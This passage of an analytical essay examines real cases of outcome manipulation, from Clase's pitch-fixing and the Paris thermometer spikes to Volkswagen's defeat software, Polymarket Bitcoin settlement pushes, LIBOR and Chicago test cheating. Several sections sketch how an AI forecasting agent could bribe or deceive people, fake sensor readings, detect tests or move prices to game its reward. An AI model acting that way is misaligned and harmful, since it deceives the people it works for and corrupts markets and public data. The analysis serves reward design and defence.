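On these figures, the pitchers took about three quarters of the profit, although Clase also put $15,000 toward the second bet. A pitcher could not fully control the result of even a single pitch. On May 28, 2025, the gamblers lost about $4,000 when a batter swung at a Clase pitch outside the strike zone, making it a strike.

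On December 7, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase on all four conspiracy counts, which covered fraud, bribery and money laundering. It convicted Ortiz of conspiring to launder money but acquitted him on the other three counts, so the account of his two pitches is still partly an allegation. At trial, prosecutors said the gamblers won at least $460,000, and the case focused on 20 pitches, 18 of them Clase's, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). The judge has not set a sentencing date.

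Clase fits the model poorly because he was well paid. His contract was worth $20 million over five years, so a $5,000 payment would make up for the risk of losing one average year's salary only if he thought the chance of getting caught was below 1 in 800. The defence lawyers made a similar point when they asked why the pitchers would risk their careers for a few thousand dollars. According to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026), prosecutors replied that Clase wanted to be a hero to his friends without spending his own money. He may also have thought nobody would ever notice. Either way, high pay protects a result less reliably than the formula suggests, because the athlete has to estimate *d* and may get it badly wrong.

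Within days of the charges, MLB (2025), the top American baseball league, announced that bookmakers with more than 98% of the US market would cap bets on single pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays, which combine several bets for a larger payout. The league reasoned that one player can decide a pitch without affecting who wins, whereas most other bets on players depend on several people. At the odds in the table, gamblers would need about 50 winning bets of $200 to recover $10,000 in bribes, and 50 such bets on one pitch would be easy to notice.

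Paying out only when a player beats a stated mark prevents rigging only if the player can't reach that mark at will. Others have suggested this rule because doing better is harder to rig than doing worse, according to Newsday. It would stop a basketball player from leaving a game early for money. But gamblers won $27,000 in May 2023 by betting that a Clase pitch would be faster than 94.95 miles per hour, and he could throw that fast whenever he liked.

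### How betting gives fixers away

Monitors look for bets that make little sense unless someone knows the result. Some compare the market's odds with odds calculated from a statistical model of the match. If the two diverge and nothing on the field explains it, somebody may have inside information. Bookmakers also look for unusually large sums bet on minor events.

Inquisitr reports that the bookmaker FanDuel flagged the betting on Ortiz's pitch of June 27, 2025. The league opened an investigation within days, and the FBI had both pitchers' phones by July 11, but by then gamblers had been betting on Clase's pitches for two years. Watching the games would not have helped much to detect the fixing. A catcher who caught seven of the suspect pitches testified that he noticed nothing unusual, and the prosecutor agreed that a pitch can be good strategy and still be fixed.

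Monitoring works only when fixers bet where monitors can see them. It could not have caught sumo wrestlers who traded wins, and it will struggle with gamblers who use illegal bookmakers or spread small bets over many accounts. An alert also isn't proof, because people bet heavily on legitimate news, such as an injury. The proof in sumo came from text messages, while prosecutors in the baseball case had messages, bank transfers and security footage of Clase withdrawing $50,000 in cash.

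### An agent that can pay but cannot play

To fix a match or a pitch, an AI agent has to pay or persuade an athlete. If it pays, it must spend at least what the athlete will accept, so a modest spending limit would stop it from bribing athletes to fix most whole matches. The limit would offer less protection against the fixing of a single point in a minor tennis match. Persuasion could also cost less than a bribe. According to the indictment, Clase first rigged a pitch in May 2023 but didn't ask for payment until April 2025, which suggests that he did it for friends at first. An agent has no such friends, but it can write to hundreds of athletes for almost no money. That is risky, because if each of 100 athletes has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, at least one almost certainly will.

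An agent rewarded for forecasts would also choose different matches from a gambler. Under FutureWorld's squared-error reward, a fix saves the agent the penalty for uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.09 for one with a 90% favourite. Surprise results earn nothing extra, so in an uneven match the agent would do better to pay the underdog to lose. The underdog would probably have lost anyway, and so gives up only 0.1*V*, compared with 0.5*V* for a player in an even match. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, the agent gets more than a third of the benefit for a fifth of the price. The result would not look suspicious either, because the favourite won.

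Betting monitors would miss this kind of fix because the agent places no bet, and its reward comes from a training program that bookmakers can't see. The developer can keep a log of every message the agent sends and every payment it makes, which is far more than investigators had in sumo or baseball before they seized the phones. If the agent has no unrecorded way to communicate, an offer to an athlete would be in that log before the match began, but someone would have to check the log to find it.

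The developer can also choose which results to reward. One player could settle a forecast of their next serve or pitch alone and lose little by doing so, while a season's final standings depend on hundreds of players and many matches. Sharp thresholds can make even long competitions risky to reward. Near the end of a season, one team may need a single win to avoid relegation while its opponent has nothing at stake, much like a wrestler with seven wins facing one with eight. A reward for forecasting which teams are relegated could then depend on a single match that one side would sell cheaply.

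## Instruments: thermometers, air monitors and emissions tests

Warming the thermometer that decides a bet on a city's temperature may take only a few minutes. Tampering with an instrument can be much easier than changing what it measures. Instruments are also easier to check, because a second one can measure the same thing.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

In early April 2026, Polymarket's contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris depended on a single Météo-France (national weather service) sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport, according to Euronews (2026). The sensor's reading jumped by about 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by about 5°C on the evening of April 15, and both times the spike became the day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on April 15 the temperature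 had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

One trader staked $119 on the April 15 contracts and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader bet that 18°C would not be the day's high, and the payout implies a market probability of only about 1 in 180. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that won nearly $14,000 on April 6 from a $735 bet, and another that turned $500 into more than $3,000 on April 15. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the typical amount for Paris that month.

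The station's data show the spikes, and Polymarket's data show the bets. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". This is strong evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor, but who did it is unknown. Nothing published proves that any of the winning traders was involved. The $119 bet was 20 times the trader's typical stake, and the trader later deleted the account. Both facts are suspicious, but a trader who was just lucky might also delete an account after being accused by strangers.

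The method is also unknown. Users of online forums suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, and the hairdryer soon became part of the story. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim) reported that nobody had confirmed the cause. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that the idea was plausible. He said a portable heat source held near the sensor's housing for a few minutes would raise the reading by several degrees and leave no obvious trace.

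The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice refers to sensors that "may have been hacked" but does not specify whether anyone reached them through a network. In July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, and Polymarket (2026) filed a legal challenge in August. At the end of August, Météo-France said the investigation was ongoing, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

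If somebody did use a portable heater, it probably cost under $200, so the main deterrent was the risk of getting caught. French law punishes distorting a data-processing system with up to five years in prison and a €150,000 fine. For a person who would value that loss at $200,000, a gain of $21,398 is worth the risk if the chance of getting caught is below about 11%. ANJ found that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, which probably lowered that chance.

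Outsiders noticed the tampering quickly. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, and Hallali, who monitors the station for his insurance clients, flagged the first spike to Météo-France. But the second spike came nine days after the first, and Polymarket used the airport's data until April 19. A system like FutureWorld, which collects results for its temperature questions the next evening, could have trained an agent on the false figure before anyone corrected it. Polymarket then switched to a station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. The contracts still depend on one station, so the switch helps only if the new sensor is harder to reach.

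### Air monitors in Chinese cities

China's central government ranks cities by air quality and judges local officials partly on the results. For years, those officials also supplied the figures. Then the government installed automatic monitors that send their readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) found that reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump. New equipment can shift readings by itself, but a rise this large suggests that officials had been underreporting pollution.

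Automation made the record harder to falsify, so some officials tampered with the instruments instead. The best-documented case is from Xi'an, and China's Supreme People's Court published it as Guiding Case No. 104. In February 2016, Li Sen, a local environmental official, helped move one of the city's 13 national monitoring stations to a university rooftop. He kept a key and memorised the password to the station's computer. Over the next month, he and his colleagues repeatedly entered the station and stuffed cotton gauze into the air sampler. The gauze caught particles before the monitor could measure them.

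On March 5, reviewers at the environment ministry noticed that the station's readings were markedly low, presumably compared with other stations. The officials had two people delete the security footage, but the ministry already had the data. A court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for damaging a computer information system, although they had used a piece of cloth to do it. Météo-France's complaint uses a similar term, "automated data processing system", and neither term means that anyone broke into a computer.

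Gauze costs almost nothing, so the main barrier was access to the sampler, which Li had through his job. But if the gauze halved the reading at one of 13 stations with otherwise similar readings, the city's average would fall by only about 4%. Officials in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, interfered with all six of the city's national stations about 100 times in the year to March 2018, by blocking the samplers or spraying them with water. This took many more people, any of whom could have exposed it, and a court convicted 16 of them.

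### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen's method of cheating emissions tests was expensive to develop, but repeating it in each car cost almost nothing. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as an unturned steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

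This case is close to gaming, because the laboratory's equipment worked properly and the car really was clean while it was on the rollers. But the test was supposed to sample ordinary driving, and the software ensured that it didn't. Volkswagen therefore corrupted the event being measured, even though it never touched the instrument.

Meeting the emissions limits honestly would have been so expensive for Volkswagen that even expensive tampering could be worthwhile. According to the statement of facts in the company's 2017 guilty plea, the decision to cheat dates from 2006, when engineers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits and sell well enough.

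For years the software allowed the cars to pass the official test, but it did not hide their emissions from portable analysers used on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted this equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the study, reportedly for about $50,000. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, passed the standard test in a Californian laboratory, but on the road one emitted as much as 35 times the limit and the other as much as 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit on the road, so the equipment and driving conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

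Volkswagen did not admit what it had done for more than a year after the results appeared in May 2014. It blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. A second measurement can show that something is wrong without showing why, so a tamperer can stall by offering innocent explanations.

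The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or roughly €2,700 for each affected car. Copying the software took little effort, but it also meant that the same evidence exposed the cheating in millions of cars. Someone who heats a thermometer has to go back for every false reading and risks getting caught each time, but getting caught once doesn't automatically expose the other false readings.

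### Choosing a second instrument

A second instrument is useful only if the tamperer can't manipulate it too. Another thermometer on the same mast at Charles de Gaulle would have warmed with the first, and a second laboratory running the same test would have passed the same Volkswagens. Measurements taken elsewhere or by other methods, and controlled by other people, exposed these cases.

The prediction market Kalshi has begun to use such a check when settling contracts. Under a deal announced in August 2026, The Weather Company, which runs weather.com, compares readings with nearby stations and weather models before Kalshi uses them, and screens out physically implausible values. The Weather Company's system also uses data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. The check matters more as more money depends on the readings. Kalshi said trading in its weather and climate contracts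 was on course for $1.1 billion a year, and some farmers use the contracts to insure against heat waves.

Comparison with neighbours limits how far someone can move a reading without causing an alert. Suppose a station normally agrees with its neighbours to within 1°C and the system flags any difference above 2°C. The system would flag a 5°C spike but miss a rise of 1.5°C. A small rise is often enough to change the outcome of a bet, because many temperature contracts cover a band of only a degree or two. The $119 bet needed only a recorded high other than 18°C, so a rise of about a degree might have won it. A careful tamperer could wait for a day when the true high was just short of the next band, then raise the reading slightly.

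Using several instruments to set the result offers more protection than using them only to look for anomalies. If a contract used the median of five stations, a tamperer would generally have to heat three of them. That would triple the cost, and if each visit carried an independent 10% chance of getting caught, the chance of getting caught at least once would rise from 10% to 27%. A day's highest temperature is especially easy to corrupt because one brief spike can set it, while the same spike would barely move the day's average.

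A second measurement also helps only if someone checks it. Volkswagen had been selling the affected cars in the United States for more than four years when the West Virginia researchers tested theirs on the road. The European Union has since required road tests with portable equipment, beginning with new car models in September 2017.

### What an agent would have to buy

The table gives rough estimates of what each tampering method required. The costs are guesses based on the methods, because what the tamperers spent is not public.

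| Case | Outlay | Access | Skill | To repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris thermometer, if someone heated it | Under $200 | A few minutes beside the sensor | Very little | Another visit |
| Xi'an air monitor | A few dollars for gauze | A key to the station | Very little | Another visit |
| Volkswagen software | Probably millions of dollars in engineers' time | Control of the engine software before sale | Expert | Almost free for each extra car |

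An AI agent without a body can't heat a sensor or block a sampler, so it would have to get a person to do it. Someone who understood the risk would want to be paid for it. If they had a 10% chance of getting caught and would lose $200,000 if they were, they should ask for at least $20,000, far more than the heater costs. But the agent could lie about the job, for example by calling it a test of the sensor. A person who believed this might do it for the price of an ordinary errand, so a spending limit protects a thermometer less well than it protects a tennis match. The air monitor would be harder to tamper with, because the agent would need someone with a key, who would probably know what the gauze was for.

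An agent could tamper with some instruments through software alone. Owners of personal weather stations commonly upload their readings over the internet, so an agent might be able to invent readings from stations that don't exist. Enough fake stations around a real one could make a false spike there look genuine, unless the checking system gave more weight to stations with verified owners. An agent with the password to a monitoring station's computer might also be able to change its settings or data remotely. If investigators find that someone reached the Paris sensor through a network, tampering could be much easier for an agent than the physical method implies, although Météo-France's physical findings suggest someone was there in person.

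Volkswagen's method would suit a software agent best. An agent that writes the control software for a car, a heat pump or a battery already has the necessary access, and coding agents can increasingly do the engineering that made the method expensive for Volkswagen. The agent wouldn't need to plan a deception, because training on a fixed test would also reinforce code that works only under test conditions. The developer can make this much harder by basing the reward on measurements from ordinary use, taken at times the agent can't predict and by equipment its code can't detect.

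## Market prices: Bitcoin contracts and interest-rate benchmarks

Unlike warming an official thermometer, buying Bitcoin is open to anyone with an account, and every purchase pushes the price up a little. A trader who has bet on the price can therefore change the price itself by trading. Checking the exchange's records would reveal nothing wrong, because people really traded at the recorded price.

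### Trading to move a settlement price

Kumar and Seppi (1990) analysed this kind of manipulation in futures, which are agreements to trade something later at a price fixed today. Many futures never lead to a delivery. Instead, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price at settlement. Kumar and Seppi showed that a trader with no special knowledge of an asset can profit on average by taking a futures position and then trading the asset to move the price that decides the payment. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) discusses an alleged case from September 2012 involving futures on individual Indian shares.

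The trader usually loses money on the push itself, because buying in a hurry raises the price, which tends to fall back before they can sell. How much they lose depends on the market's depth, meaning how much someone has to buy to move the price. Suppose it takes *G* bitcoins to raise the price by $1, and the trader needs a rise of *m* dollars. They buy *Gm* bitcoins and pay *m*/2 dollars too much for each, on average. If they can later sell at the original price, they lose:

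**½ × *G* × *m*²**

If half a bitcoin moves the price by $1, a $40 push takes 20 bitcoins and loses $400, plus trading fees. An $80 push loses $1,600. Pushing is cheapest when few people are trading and the price is already close to the level that decides the bet. The gain depends on the size of the bet, which can be much larger than the loss. However, Kumar and Seppi found that profits fall to zero as more manipulators compete.

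### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start. A new contract begins every five minutes, day and night. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) used the launch as a natural experiment and compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after it. The earlier period was 100 days in 2025, when Polymarket had no short Bitcoin contracts of this type, and the later period was the first 56 days of the five-minute contract.

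After the launch, large one-sided orders began to arrive on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. The imbalance between buying and selling in those seconds, compared with the rest of the period, was 50% higher than before the launch. The price also moved more, then partly reversed within ten seconds. Price moves that reflect news usually last, so the reversal suggests that some of the trading was not based on new information.

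Other things could have changed on Binance between 2025 and 2026, so Dai and colleagues also compared contracts within the later period. In about 6% of them, traders on Polymarket still put the chance of a rise between 40% and 60% with ten seconds left. Pushing the Bitcoin price is most likely to decide these close contracts, and the jump in one-sided trading was 3.9 times as large in them as in the rest. About a quarter of the final price move then reversed, compared with a tenth in the other contracts. A general change in Bitcoin trading would not explain why the jump was larger when the Polymarket bet was close.

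The contract settled on a figure from Chainlink, a service that collects prices from many exchanges and takes medians, rather than on Binance's price alone. This gives less protection than using several weather stations would, because exchange prices aren't independent. When Bitcoin becomes more expensive on Binance, traders profit by buying it elsewhere and selling it on Binance until the gap closes. Their trades spread the manipulator's push to the other exchanges. Binance's price was typically about 0.025% away from Chainlink's, and it ended on the winning side of the bet about 85% of the time.

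To find the individual contracts most likely to include a push, Dai and colleagues divided the imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same period. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, as manipulated. The final imbalance averaged $1.7 million in these contracts and $68,000 in the others. The labelled contracts were more common at weekends and during the American night, when *G* is small.

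A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when a push went against it, compared with 1% of the time without a push. A trader who spent $1,000 on the unlikely side at 10 cents a contract would hold 10,000 contracts, worth an average of $100 if that side had a 1% chance of winning and $3,400 if it had a 34% chance.

A large order moves the price whatever the reason for it, so the 34% figure alone doesn't prove manipulation. Some of the 1,613 contracts were probably not manipulated. After Polymarket removed most of the incentive to push the price, 6.2% of contracts still exceeded the same threshold, down from 10.3% just before the change. The evidence for manipulation comes mainly from the timing, the close contracts and what happened after the change.

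### Who made the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each account's profit but not identify its owner. They classified an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 from them overall. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 qualified. Together, these accounts made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the manipulated contracts, and professional market makers, who earn money by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, lost $0.6 million.

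Dai and colleagues used profits to infer that these 821 wallets had pushed the price, which nobody observed directly. A trader could also be flagged because of luck or skill. Breaking even elsewhere doesn't rule out luck, because people chosen for a lucky streak usually do no better than average the rest of the time. Stricter and looser tests gave totals between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, so the choice of cut-off matters less than the choice to infer manipulation from profits.

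The $8.2 million also excludes Polymarket's fees and any loss on the Bitcoin trades. It averages about $5,100 per manipulated contract, or 0.3% of the average final imbalance. If the wallets' owners placed all of those orders, they made money only if opening and closing their Bitcoin positions cost them less than 0.3%.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset the loss by buying Bitcoin. Dai and colleagues reply that pushes often overturned contracts that were almost decided. A small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of such a contract, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Market makers also built up their positions gradually, while the Bitcoin orders came in a burst at the end.

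Market makers hedging at the last moment may account for a little of the late trading, but they can't account for most of it. In contracts where the push was upwards, market makers as a group had typically sold about 1,350 more "up" contracts than they held when the last ten seconds began. They could lose at most about $1,400 on these, and covering that loss wouldn't require $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

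### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Polymarket already had a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract that settled by the same rule. When it was the most heavily traded of these contracts, one-sided trading in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues found no reversal. In their model, this is because Bitcoin tends to drift further from its starting price during a longer contract, so a push of a given size can change the result less often.

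This can't be the whole explanation. If Bitcoin's price moves randomly, its typical distance from its starting price grows with the square root of time, so tripling the contract's length makes close finishes only about 42% rarer. Even when the fifteen-minute contract was close, trading rose modestly at most. The fifteen-minute figures come from the months before the five-minute launch, so perhaps traders hadn't yet discovered the trick or built software for it.

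Averaging the settlement price provides stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. On August 7, Polymarket replaced the single prices at the start and end of each period with averages. From August 14, the five-minute contract used 60-second averages.

Suppose a push raises the price by $40 for the last ten seconds of the minute. The average then rises by:

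(50 × $0 + 10 × $40) / 60 = $6.67

This is a sixth of $40, because the higher price counts for only ten of the 60 seconds. To raise the average by $40 in the last ten seconds, the trader would have to push the price up by $240. By the formula above, the trader would need 120 bitcoins instead of 20 and would lose $14,400 instead of $400, which is 36 times as much. In general, if the average covers *W* seconds and the push lasts for *s* of them, the loss is ½ × *G* × (*mW*/*s*)².

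The trader could instead hold the price $40 higher for the whole minute. If the price fell back completely every ten seconds, this would take six pushes and lose $2,400. If the price fell back more slowly, the loss would be smaller. But the trader would have to start a minute before the end, when it is less clear how big a push they need, and other people would have time to sell to them.

The table shows how often the less likely side won before and after the change, according to Dai and colleagues. The market's estimate comes from 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before under the new one, when a late push on the price could first affect each settlement.

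| Market's chance for the favourite | Old rule: push against favourite | Old rule: no large push | New rule: push against favourite | New rule: no large push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

The old-rule figures cover February to April, and the new-rule figures cover August 14 to October 31. Large late orders continued under the new rule, but they no longer helped the side they favoured.

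Dai and colleagues applied their profit test to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. Over the 79 days from August 14, only 323 of those wallets still traded, and the group made $8,000 on such contracts.

Some fall was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the wallets for their earlier profits. But luck and ordinary skill probably explain only a small part of the $7.4 million. In the paper's appendix, the researchers applied the same profit test to the contracts with the most one-sided trading in the final minute under the new rule, and found 184 wallets that made $1.1 million. The number of contracts was similar, although about a third less money was traded on each. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price for the whole minute.

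Under the old rule, an AI agent could have done all of this through software, without bribing an athlete or sending someone to a sensor. It would have needed only two trading accounts and enough capital. Limiting its losses would have been weak protection because the push in the example loses just $400, but the push takes 20 bitcoins, so limiting how much the agent could trade at once would have worked better.

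The agent might also have learned the trick without planning it. There are 288 contracts a day, so an agent rewarded for total trading profit would sometimes buy Bitcoin just before one of its contracts settled. If those purchases tended to increase its profit, training would reinforce them.

### LIBOR: a price that banks reported

Moving a market price requires a trade, but until LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate) was reformed, someone could move it with an email. LIBOR was meant to measure the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates of the rate they would have to pay, and the administrator discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter and averaged the rest.

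With 16 banks on the panel, LIBOR was the average of the middle eight estimates. A bank that raised its estimate by 0.08 percentage points and stayed among those eight would raise LIBOR by 0.01 points, which is worth about $250,000 on a three-month payment tied to $10 billion. Zhang (2022), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, puts the total face value of contracts based on interest rates at more than $100 trillion. Duffie and Stein (2014), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial-Market Benchmarks*, explain that these contracts let traders take positions large enough to profit from tiny distortions.

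Press reports in 2008 revealed that banks had submitted dishonest estimates. Regulators fined Barclays in 2012, and a dozen firms eventually paid more than $9 billion, according to Money and Banking, a blog on finance. In the rule for when tampering is profitable, the outlay *K* was almost nothing, so the only real deterrent was the expected loss from getting caught, *dL*. For years the chance of getting caught, *d*, must have seemed very low. A false estimate left no unusual trades, and banks made too few of these loans for anyone to check the estimates against the rates on actual loans.

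Basing LIBOR only on real loans would have stopped banks from making up figures, but not from making a few loans at distorted rates. Duffie and Stein conclude that such a small lending market can't safely support so many contracts, and they recommend basing LIBOR on more types of transactions and moving many contracts to other rates. The panel for dollar LIBOR closed in June 2023. Dollar LIBOR's main replacement is based on overnight loans backed by US government debt, a market worth more than $1 trillion a day.

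### How to weight the trades

In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) treat a benchmark as an estimate of an asset's fair value, calculated from the trades of people who may profit by distorting it. They look for the best way to weight those trades. If every trade counted equally, a manipulator could move the benchmark with many tiny trades at false prices. Giving larger trades more weight helps, but if the weight rises more slowly than size, a manipulator gains by splitting a large trade into small ones. When the administrator can't detect or deter this, Duffie and Dworczak find that the best unbiased linear formula is the volume-weighted average price, which weights each trade in proportion to its size.

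Suppose people trade $100 million of an asset while the benchmark is being set, and a manipulator buys $1 million of that at 1% above the fair price. The manipulator overpays by $10,000 and raises the benchmark by 0.01%. If the manipulator holds contracts worth $100 million, that rise earns $10,000, which only covers the loss. Doubling the purchase or the premium doubles both the loss and the gain, so manipulation is profitable only if the manipulator's contracts are worth more than everything traded in that time.

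This simplification assumes that other traders' prices stay the same and that the manipulator really loses the $10,000. Two colluding traders could avoid a combined loss by trading with each other at a false price, since one would gain what the other lost. Duffie and Dworczak also identify the one linear formula that resists a particular form of collusion. The calculation doesn't apply to contracts like Polymarket's, where a tiny price change can decide whether the holder gets $1 or nothing.

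*How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014), which summarizes an early version of this work, suggests including more transactions and averaging over a longer window. Both changes reduce the effect of a false trade. A longer window also makes the benchmark less current, which matters little for a monthly interest payment but more for a five-minute bet, where a 60-second average already covers a fifth of the contract's duration.

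### Moving the forecast or moving the event

Many economists doubt that manipulation does prediction markets much harm. In a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because manipulators trade at bad prices, and better-informed people then have more to gain by trading against them and correcting the price. Dai and colleagues report that Rhode and Strumpf (2008) examined past attempts to manipulate political betting markets and found that prices soon returned to their earlier levels.

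These findings concern attempts to move the market's forecast, while the Bitcoin traders moved the event being forecast. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election and a supporter buys contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. The purchases don't change any votes. Anyone who sells at 60 cents makes an average of 10 cents per contract, and their selling pushes the price back down. When someone moves the price of Bitcoin itself, the contract pays out differently, so betting against the manipulator on Polymarket loses money. People can still profit by selling Bitcoin to the manipulator, but the contract may settle before the price falls back, even if that takes only ten seconds.

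A false forecast can last longer than the older studies suggest. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly moved prices up or down by five percentage points, or left them alone, in 817 markets on Manifold, where people mostly bet with play money. Only about 25% of the effect had disappeared after a week, and 41% after 60 days in the markets that were still open. Rhode and Strumpf's earlier experiment used just 15 bets on two related markets, which made lasting effects harder to detect.

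The prices recovered more in busier markets. In the first week, 33% of the effect disappeared in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. Recovery also seemed faster when another forecasting site, Metaculus, had the same question, probably because traders could check its estimate. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a simulated election market. A wealthy trader with a mistaken view could shift the price for a while, and the shift lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

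Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately chose markets whose prices were cheap to move, and none of their main trades cost more than about $2. The typical market had a few dozen traders at most. In a follow-up in 110 real-money markets, trades cost an average of $15.72, and prices again only partly recovered over about a week. These results provide little evidence about a presidential election market with millions of dollars at stake, but many prediction markets are small.

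An agent rewarded only on the final result gains nothing by moving the market price. But some questions take years to settle, so a developer might score the agent against next month's market price instead. On a small market, the agent could then make its forecast look right by spending about $2 to move the price, and much of that change would probably remain when the developer checked.

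## Public-service targets: school tests and hospital waiting times

Teachers and hospital managers often keep the records that others use to judge them, much as the LIBOR banks supplied the figures that decided their own profits. Falsifying those records can take a few minutes and cost almost nothing.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, children in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. From 1996, the school system put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. It could close a school that failed to improve, and dismiss or reassign the staff. It also began holding back pupils in some grades if their scores were too low.

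After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. This gave anyone who wanted to change answers access to the sheets and an innocent reason to be erasing marks.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs of cheating in the answers pupils gave between 1993 and 2000. One sign is a jump in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, because the pupils never learned what their altered answers suggested. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class's gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and calculated:

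(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets about 1.8. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.5, which gives about 1.15.

The other sign is an unlikely pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions on many sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt also checked whether a class's answers agreed unusually often, whether the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

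An honest class can have suspicious answers, or a jump in scores followed by a drop. Among the three quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the two signs were only slightly related. But among the most suspicious classes, the chance of a jump followed by a drop rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attribute this rise to cheating, and estimate that staff cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. When they shuffled the pupils into imaginary classes and applied the same method, they found no cheating.

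The true share is probably higher, because the method often misses moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering some real answers. They caught fewer than 60% of cases when they corrected the same six questions for half a class, and 34% when they scattered the corrections. The method wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who raised scores by the same amount.

Cheating increased with the stakes. By the strictest definition, about 1.1% of classes looked suspicious on any one part of the test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy and the policy of holding pupils back each raised that rate by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Strong classes showed no significant change. The threat of replacing staff was enough by itself, since the school system didn't do this at any elementary school on probation in those years.

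Teachers also cheated less when it took more effort. Classes that combined two grades, and so sat two different tests, were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating. Teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, whose scores were easiest to raise above the reading threshold.

### The retest

In 2002 the school system let the economists Jacob and Levitt help choose which classes to retest (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in 76 of these classes. The others were controls, some with large gains but no suspicious answer patterns and some chosen at random. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

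| Classes | Year's gain on original test | Year's gain on retest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | −16.2 |
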